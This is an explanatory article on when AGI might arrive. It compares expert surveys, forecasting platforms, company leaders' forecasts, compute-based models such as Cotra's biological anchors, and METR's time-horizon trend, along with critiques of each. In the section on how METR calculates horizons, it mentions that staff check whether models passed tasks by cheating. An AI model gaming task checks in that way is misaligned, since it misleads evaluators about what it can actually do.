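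An earlier LEAP question shows how easily readers can miss this distinction. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question had actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid", would have answered 23%. The AGI question is better because it asks for a probability and then a year. Slow recognition might add a few years to the panel's dates, but it would have to be very slow to account for most of the wait until 2050.

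The panel's median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more, and the median superforecaster said 2028. The experts therefore expect a gap of about twenty years between AI that reliably does a day's programming and AI that beats very good professionals in every desk job. Their dates for the second may be so late because they think the last few occupations will be very hard to automate, or that programming is a poor guide to other desk jobs.

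The panel also rated AI on a scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039 that AGI has arrived. The comparison is loose because one figure is a mean and the other comes from medians. Still, the panel apparently sees a substantial chance of AI that matters as much as farming did but isn't AGI by the panel's definition.

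Panellists' expectations have also risen. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI both in mid-2025 and in this wave, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The wave closed in May, so these answers don't reflect AI's mathematical results in the autumn of 2026.

### Metaculus and the superforecasters

In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave, on average, a 25% chance of a general AI system by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, their median estimate was about 50 years away. By January 2025, they gave a 25% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. Over the following year, both dates moved two years later, so the wait until the 50% date grew from roughly six years to seven.

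FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared people who had published at least two dated forecasts for roughly the same milestone, when machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, several moved them later, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. FutureSearch adds that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they can, they should make it now.

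Sarma and colleagues think the general shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, forecasting platforms and models. This agreement adds some weight, but less than it would if the forecasters had worked independently, because they all watch the same product launches and read each other's forecasts.

80,000 Hours thinks the Metaculus definition is too strict because its model-car test requires robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI. It also thinks the definition is too loose, because a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs. None of the tests involves a long project or a new scientific idea. It's hard to say which effect is bigger, so the forecast date for AGI in the ordinary sense could be earlier or later.

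Other forecasters have used the same definition, so it is still useful for comparing groups. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of meeting it by about 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an exceptionally good record and a strong interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030. Some of this gap of almost two decades is probably due to timing, since the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT and Samotsvety's own dates also became earlier after 2022. The rest presumably reflects who took part. The superforecasters of 2022 knew less about AI, and some of their predictions about the computing power used in training soon proved wrong. Samotsvety and the Metaculus crowd know more, but people who forecast AI in their spare time tend to think already that it's a big deal. All three groups earned their reputations by forecasting elections, wars and economic figures a year or two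 ahead. Nobody knows how well that skill carries over to an unprecedented event that may be decades away.

### Company leaders

The heads of the leading AI companies give the earliest dates. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei had all predicted AGI within five years, or by spring 2030. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that leaders at these companies still expected AGI in one to four years.

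Amodei, Hassabis and Altman were predicting different things. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. By AGI, Hassabis generally means a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, which is more demanding than the definition in OpenAI's charter, based on "most economically valuable work". Altman's recent statement of OpenAI's principles does not define AGI. The word "could" is also ambiguous, because a leader who says that AI could surpass us by 2027 may think the chance is 20% or 80%, and only the second would put that leader's median forecast before 2028.

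Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that forecast as missed.

Predicting AGI within a few years helps company leaders raise money and hire, and the people who come to run AGI companies are unusually optimistic about AGI. But they also know what their unreleased models can do, which outsiders have to guess. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026, and found that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected slower progress than occurred. That is a good reason to take the leaders' forecasts about next year's models seriously, but a weaker reason to trust their AGI forecasts, because seeing the next model early helps less with those and the incentive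 to name a close date is just as strong.

Their employees' views have a similar problem. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the big AI companies. Company staff may be better informed because they have watched AI do more of their own work, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to join those companies. Both explanations are probably true, and 25 interviews can't show how much each contributes.

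Some independent forecasters also give early dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down, though that milestone covers only AI research.

The forecasts below use different definitions and come from different years, so a later date in one row need not contradict an earlier date in another. The newest AGI forecasts from large groups, Metaculus and LEAP, have medians 14 to 17 years apart. Some of that gap arises because LEAP uses a much broader test of professional work and waits for agreement, and some because of who chooses to forecast on Metaculus.

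| Who | When they forecast | Milestone | Early point | Even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, averaged by Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | HLMI | 20% by 2031 | 2047 |
| AI researchers, averaged by Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 10% by 2037 | 2116 |
| The same researchers, reanalysed by Adamczewski | October 2023 | Both of the above, pooled | 20% by 2048 | 2073 |
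| 33 superforecasters | 2022 | General AI, as Metaculus defines it | 25% by about 2048 | – |
| Samotsvety | 2023 | General AI, as Metaculus defines it | 28% by 2030 | – |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | General AI, as Metaculus defines it | 25% by 2029 | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists, given that they do so before 2100 | 25% by 2039 | 2050 |
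| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | – | 2047 |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | By April 2025 | AGI, each in his own sense | "Within five years", with no probability | – |

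## How do models based on computing power produce a date?

A forecaster using a model based on computing power estimates how much it would take to train AGI, projects how much developers will have each year, and finds the year when they will have enough. These steps are easier to inspect than the reasoning behind dates from surveys and forecasting platforms, which usually isn't shown. Moravec and Kurzweil did something similar, but they estimated when computers would match a working brain and left out the much larger amount of computing power needed for training.

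These models usually use effective compute as their unit, which is the computing power used in training, scaled up to account for better algorithms. Anson Ho explains the idea in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the operations, a training run of 10^26 operations with that method has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 relative to the old method. Better training data counts in the same way.

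If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the wait in years is:

t = log(required / current) / log(yearly growth factor)

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Ho's best guess is that better software contributes another 10× a year, so effective compute, which combines the two, grows 50× a year.

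Suppose, for illustration, that AGI would take 10^32 operations with today's algorithms. That is 200,000 times Grok 4's total, so t = log(200,000) / log(50) = 5.3 / 1.7, or about 3.1 years. If AGI needs a thousand times more, t is 8.3 / 1.7, or 4.9 years, so a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than two years.

| Yearly gain from software | Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait if AGI needs 10^32 operations | Wait if AGI needs 10^35 operations |
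|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 5.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 3× | 15× | 4.5 years | 7.1 years |
| 10× | 50× | 3.1 years | 4.9 years |
| 50× | 250× | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of Ho's very wide 80% range for software progress. Published estimates run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of roughly 3× to 4×, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at a far higher figure by tracking the model that reaches each level of ability with the least compute.

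Multiplying the two growth rates together is also a problem because software progress may depend partly on the size of training runs. Ho describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23, its advantage exceeds 20,000 times. So some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may come from a few old ideas that improve efficiency more as training runs grow. If developers stopped making training runs bigger, some of the measured software progress would probably stop too.

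### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known attempt to estimate the requirement. "TAI" is transformative AI, and Cotra wrote the report at Open Philanthropy. She guessed that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that a transformative model would need about ten times as many, because people design such things less efficiently than evolution does. A neural network of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The cost of training it is:

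operations = (operations per second) × (seconds per training example) × (number of examples)

Larger models need more examples. Cotra calls the number of seconds per example the effective horizon length, meaning how long the model works before it gets feedback. Predicting the next word takes about a second, but practising how to learn a new profession might take months per attempt. Cotra was more uncertain about this number than any other, so she split the calculation into short, medium and long horizons. The short-horizon version has a median of 32 seconds per example. With about 3 × 10^13 examples and 10^16 operations per second, the total is 10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13, or roughly 10^31 operations.

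She added three anchors that estimate the cost in other ways.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times the computation in a brain's first 32 years | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, seconds to minutes per example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, years per example | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
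| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, typically hours per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, typically a year per example | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode worm. About 10^21 creatures, each performing 10^4 operations a second for 10^16 seconds, would perform 10^41 operations in total. The lifetime anchor starts at only 10^24 operations, about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra gave it little weight because AlphaStar cost around $1 million to train, so if a slightly bigger run could transform the economy, some company would probably have done it already.

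Cotra then projected computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress. She treated "none of these" as meaning no transformative AI this century. Her median was about 2050. A comparison by Epoch AI lists it as 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031 and 78% by 2100.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030. One reason was that she now set a lower threshold, because she thought AI able to automate most AI research would transform the world almost as quickly as AI able to automate science in general. In January 2026, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that there was a 5% chance AI would outperform the world's leading expert in every field by the end of the year. By August, according to her *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), AI was reaching the milestones she had set in January 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

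### Epoch's direct approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, estimated the requirement without using the brain at all. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error from its size and training data. The version that Epoch AI used has the form:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of one), N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The gap L − E therefore measures how much the model's writing differs from human writing.

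Suppose the gap is 0.01. Each token of the model's output then gives a perfect judge, on average, 0.01 units of evidence that a machine wrote it. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about 4.6 units (the natural logarithm of 100), or 460 tokens. People are worse judges, and Epoch AI's median guess is that they need 53 times as many tokens, about 24,000. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600, so an expert could read a whole paper written by the model without being able to tell that a machine wrote it. Under this scaling law, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes between 10^32 and 10^33 operations.

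Barnett stresses in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that this is an upper bound. Copying people perfectly is harder than matching their ability, since a model can be better than people and still easy to tell apart from them. The bound depends on the assumption that imitating scientific papers well requires the ability to do science. That seems mostly right for reasoning, but less so for experiments, since a convincing paper can report results that nobody obtained.

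Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* used the method to estimate dates. Because the calculated requirements were an upper bound, its researchers lowered them (from 10^32 operations to 10^30, for example), and they added projections for spending, chips and algorithms. The median date was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI presented this as the result if the trends continue, and did not endorse it as an overall forecast. It revised the inputs several times in 2023. In January 2024 it stopped assuming that transformative AI would arrive by 2100, and in March it disabled the interactive controls.

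The 2029 median could still be right, but the scaling law describes less of AI development than it did in 2023. The law covers learning to predict text, and developers have since made large gains by training models to reason through problems. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes an analysis of why GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

### Does the brain tell us anything?

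The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks biological anchors are worthless for predicting when AGI will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how fast knowledge of AI design improves, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the available computing power, but he thinks they know almost nothing about how much AGI needs. Moravec's forecast of computing power was right, but it didn't help him predict when AGI would arrive.

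Yudkowsky also expects a good design to need less computation than a brain. Neurons are so slow that a brain can perform only about 100 steps in sequence during a quick act of perception, so it has to do an enormous amount in parallel. A chip can perform billions of steps in sequence. Evolution has also had little time to refine general intelligence.

Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report's argument does not depend on AGI resembling a brain. If a brute-force method would work and developers can afford it by a certain year, somebody will probably have built AGI by then, using either that method or a cheaper one. The anchors therefore suggest a rough latest date for AGI, and an unforeseen better design would only make it arrive sooner.

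Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and doubted that brute force would work at all. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stall "at not very far beyond the GPT-3 level", at about what GPT-4 would be able to do. That now looks wrong, because models descended from GPT-3 have gone far beyond GPT-4. But developers also changed the training methods, so nobody has tested his exact claim.

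He seems to have been right that AI can do a lot with less computation than a brain uses. Planned Obsolescence gives rough figures of 10^15 operations a second for a child's brain and 4 × 10^11 operations per token for a leading model. At a few tokens a second, about the speed of human speech, the model uses around a thousandth as much computation as the brain and a ten-thousandth of what Cotra assumed for transformative AI. If such a model, or one ten times larger, becomes AGI, the anchors based on brain size will have been much too high. They would still be upper bounds, so this would weaken Cotra's median more than Karnofsky's argument.

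Yudkowsky also pointed out that 2050 was thirty years away when Cotra wrote, and that AI forecasters are notorious for always saying AGI is thirty years away. Karnofsky replied that "a few decades" had been a good answer for the last few decades given his own view of when AI would arrive, and an even better one given Yudkowsky's.

### Which of Cotra's inputs held up

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with John Crox's 2025 review, which used data from Epoch AI. Cotra was close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper. She left out growth in the length of training runs, which had a small effect. Her main error was on algorithmic efficiency, which she expected to improve about 30% a year but which improved about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7× a year, compared with the roughly 3.6× she had expected.

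Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers could not work on that goal directly. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

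In the formula, this error shifts the date by ten years. In 2020, the largest language model had taken about 10^23 operations to train. Getting from there to the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10^34 takes about 21 years at 3.6× growth a year, which gives 2041, and about 11 years at 10.7×, which gives 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2041 because she also expected growth in spending to slow. Crox put the newer growth rates into a model by Tom Davidson that builds on Cotra's and in which AI also speeds up research, and got 2030.

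Grok 4 came out five years after Cotra's report. If software improved 3× a year over that time, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms, and if it improved 10× a year, to about 5 × 10^31. Either figure is past the median for Cotra's lifetime anchor, and the higher one is also past the short-horizon anchor. The leading training run would reach the medium-horizon anchor in early 2030 at the slower rate, or in early 2027 at the faster one.

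These dates are earlier than Cotra's only because growth has been faster, as the anchors are unchanged. The anchors remain mostly untested. AI training has passed the lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI, which is modest evidence against that anchor, but nothing so far shows whether the medium-horizon anchor is too high or too low by a factor of 1,000. At current growth rates, a model can give a reasonable date even if its theory of intelligence is poor.

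Astral Codex Ten also relays a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research that Cotra used a wide distribution for the computing requirement but single values for algorithmic progress and falling prices. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as many forecasters' current median dates. Sarma and colleagues report that models of this kind now centre on the 2030s, and want independent teams to test the assumptions as rigorously as climate or economic models are tested.

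### Power, chips and money

All the short waits in this section depend on computing power continuing to grow at roughly its recent rate. Epoch AI thinks this growth can continue until 2030. It will be much harder to sustain after that.

Money is the tightest limit. The cost of training leading models rises about 3.5× a year, and a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5× as much computing each year. Together these account for the 5× annual growth in training compute, so most of that growth comes from spending. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, and that this spending is growing 4× a year. At that rate, it would reach about $10 trillion a year in four years, nearly a tenth of world output in 2023. Either the growth slows before then, or AI will already be earning enough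 to count as transformative.

Chip production is also growing more slowly than training runs. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023. If training runs keep growing at 5× a year, the largest run's share of the world's chips will double every year, so a share of 2% would become 64% in five years. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Their training runs can outgrow chip production for a while if the companies take a larger share, but that share can grow at most three- to fivefold. They also need chips to serve customers, whose demand appears to be growing much faster than supply.

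Electricity looks less restrictive over the next two years. The biggest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough power for about a million American homes, and developers can build a gigawatt site in about two years. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of the chips' top speed, it could complete a training run of about 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. That is ten times Grok 4's total, and close to the size the leading run would reach in late 2026 if growth were 5× a year. Meta expects to have a site with about two and a half times Colossus 2's capacity by January 2028.

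If spending stopped growing around 2030, cheaper chips and better software would still add effective compute, but more slowly. With software gains of 3× a year, effective compute would grow 4.5× a year instead of 15×, and each 1,000-fold increase in the compute required would add 4.6 years to the wait instead of 2.5. Software progress might also slow if it depends on larger training runs. Someone who trusts these models should therefore put a lot of probability on the next several years and spread the rest over a long period afterwards.

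## Can a date be read off the trend in what AI systems can do?

Forecasters who base their models on computing power have to guess how much of it AGI would need. Others avoid that guess by measuring what AI systems can do, plotting the results over time and extending the line. They most often extend the trend measured by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

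METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains why task length is worth measuring. AI agents, which are models that take many actions in a row to finish a job, usually had the knowledge for each step but struggled to string the steps together. The time a human expert needed for a task was therefore a good predictor of whether an AI would succeed.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

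METR starts with a set of tasks, which numbered 228 in the version it released in January 2026. They range from a few seconds of work to more than 20 hours, and most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a program that marks the result as pass or fail.

METR then pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. For tasks without reliable human times, an expert estimates the length.

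Next, the AI attempts each task, typically six to eight times, and METR's staff look for passes that it got by cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Slightly rearranged, METR's equation is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives an 80% time horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

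If h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which is close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 (released by Anthropic in February 2026), the model has a 50% chance of success on a 12-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, so the length of task it can do depends heavily on how reliable it has to be.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects some common misreadings of time horizons. The hours in a 12-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works alone, and agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every 12-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand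 one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

### How fast the horizon doubles

In March 2025, METR found that the longest horizon among leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, added long tasks, removed flawed ones, and put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

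| Tasks used | Models covered | Doubling time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 2019–2025 | 196 days (METR rounds this to seven months) | 162–223 days |
| Original set | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | – |
| November 2026 set | Recent leading models | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | – |

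These figures are good evidence that progress sped up after 2023, but little evidence that it sped up again in 2026. The November figure of 110 days is within January's interval for models since 2023, and it indicates slower progress than January's figure for models since 2024.

Changing the tasks also made the trend steeper. On the January set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. But the speed-up doesn't depend entirely on the new tasks. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had already estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 210 days historically. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to a different benchmark and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of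 3.8 to 5.8 months.

The horizon grows about 3.3× a year if it doubles every seven months, and 10× if it doubles every 3.6 months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a response to the January update, suggests that the faster pace came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewarded for correct answers. Companies had been multiplying their spending on it from a low base, which they cannot do for long, so the post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 suggests that the slowdown hadn't started by then, but the predicted period includes 2027.

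### From a working week to a working month

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the horizon after t months is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

If H₀ is the horizon today and d is the doubling time in months, the time to reach a target horizon H is t = d × log₂(H / H₀) months.

For much of 2026, 16 hours was a sensible starting point, because METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long. Reaching it from 16 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or about 12 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months and 24 months if each takes seven. The November measurement raises the starting point to about 40 hours, so a working month is now 2.1 doublings away. The table counts from November 2026.

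| Target for the 50% horizon | Doublings from 40 hours | If each takes 3.6 months | If each takes seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Five working years (10,000 hours) | 8.0 | Spring 2029 | Mid-2031 |

An error in the starting point shifts the forecast dates only modestly. If the true horizon today is 20 hours, every date moves later by one doubling time, which is at most seven months. The doubling time matters much more than the starting point for distant targets.

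An AI with a month-long horizon would be extraordinary, but it would not be AGI under most definitions. It would fail half the time on month-long tasks. If its curve had the same shape as Opus 4.6's, its 80% horizon would be about 17 hours. METR compares AIs with people new to a project, such as freelancers or recent hires. An experienced employee who knows the code and the colleagues may do the same job much faster. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

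The biggest problem is that nearly all the tasks involve computing. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An AI could therefore have a horizon of a month in software and of minutes in some other desk job. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires an AI to beat very good professionals in both.

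### Tasks that need judgement

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, so it is unusually easy to improve AI systems at programming and mathematics. METR's tasks were biased towards the same kind of work because a program had to score them. The November update therefore included some AI research tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them.

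In one test, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's researchers found none of the proposals useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both are small samples of judgement, and in the first, METR's researchers were grading work very close to their own. But designing good tests is a large part of AI research, so the first result bears directly on how soon AI could do that research unaided.

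Models are also getting better at writing proposals. METR rated those from recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. If METR's bar is for basic competence, these ratings are probably compatible with none of the proposals being useful. They are also not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

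Evidence from real workplaces also suggests a large gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI do, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google about how well AI handles their employees' research tasks. Naam found that the METR trend would suggest 80% horizons for the same models that are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Another of Naam's comparisons implies that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon was about 12 minutes.

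Naam's ratios are rough because the METR figures were converted from another index rather than measured. Some internal tasks may also have been impossible as written, and even a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Still, these problems would have to be severe to explain a 33-fold difference, and OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

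### How solid are the measurements?

Until November 2026, METR had very few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. None took longer than 30 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. But Cotra also reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, which is hard to attribute to noise.

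The human times are also uncertain. METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated, on average, the length of the tasks that appear longest. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

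Another error has the opposite effect and understates the AIs' horizons. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* objects that METR counts only people who succeeded within an eight-hour limit. If half the people who try a task give up, the average time of the rest makes the task look easier than it is. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the AIs' horizons rose by 28–47%.

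The choice of curve can also produce odd results. A logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability, so when a model fails one, the fitted curve flattens and crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were better. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

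METR's main reply is that nearly all of these alternatives fall inside the wide intervals it already publishes. It considers the mix of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the statistics. For example, leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. METR also tested whether a straight line or a hyperbola fit the data up to March 2025 better than an exponential, and neither did.

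Most of these errors have little effect on the doubling time. If METR overestimates every horizon by half, the line on the chart moves up but its slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One bias could still change the slope. If stronger professionals took the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

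Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at Berkeley, raise a deeper problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's equation assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs passed it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

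The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their model predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did. They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, and for the strongest models the two methods give nearly the same results.

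Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at 30 hours, but forecasts depend on longer tasks. They see no reason in advance to expect those tasks to continue the straight line. If difficulty levels off, so that a six-month task is barely harder than a six-week one, horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in AI. If difficulty rises more steeply, perhaps because long projects require a model to keep learning, the doubling time could lengthen while AI improves as fast as ever. METR's November tasks have begun to cover this range, but the extrapolation to a working year still depends on how difficulty changes beyond 30 hours.

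### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Like Nguyen and Fithian's model, it estimates each AI's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare AIs tested on different benchmarks. It covers more subjects than METR's tasks, but its points don't correspond to anything as concrete as hours of work.

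The ranking of the very best models depends on the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took the lead with an overall score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167.

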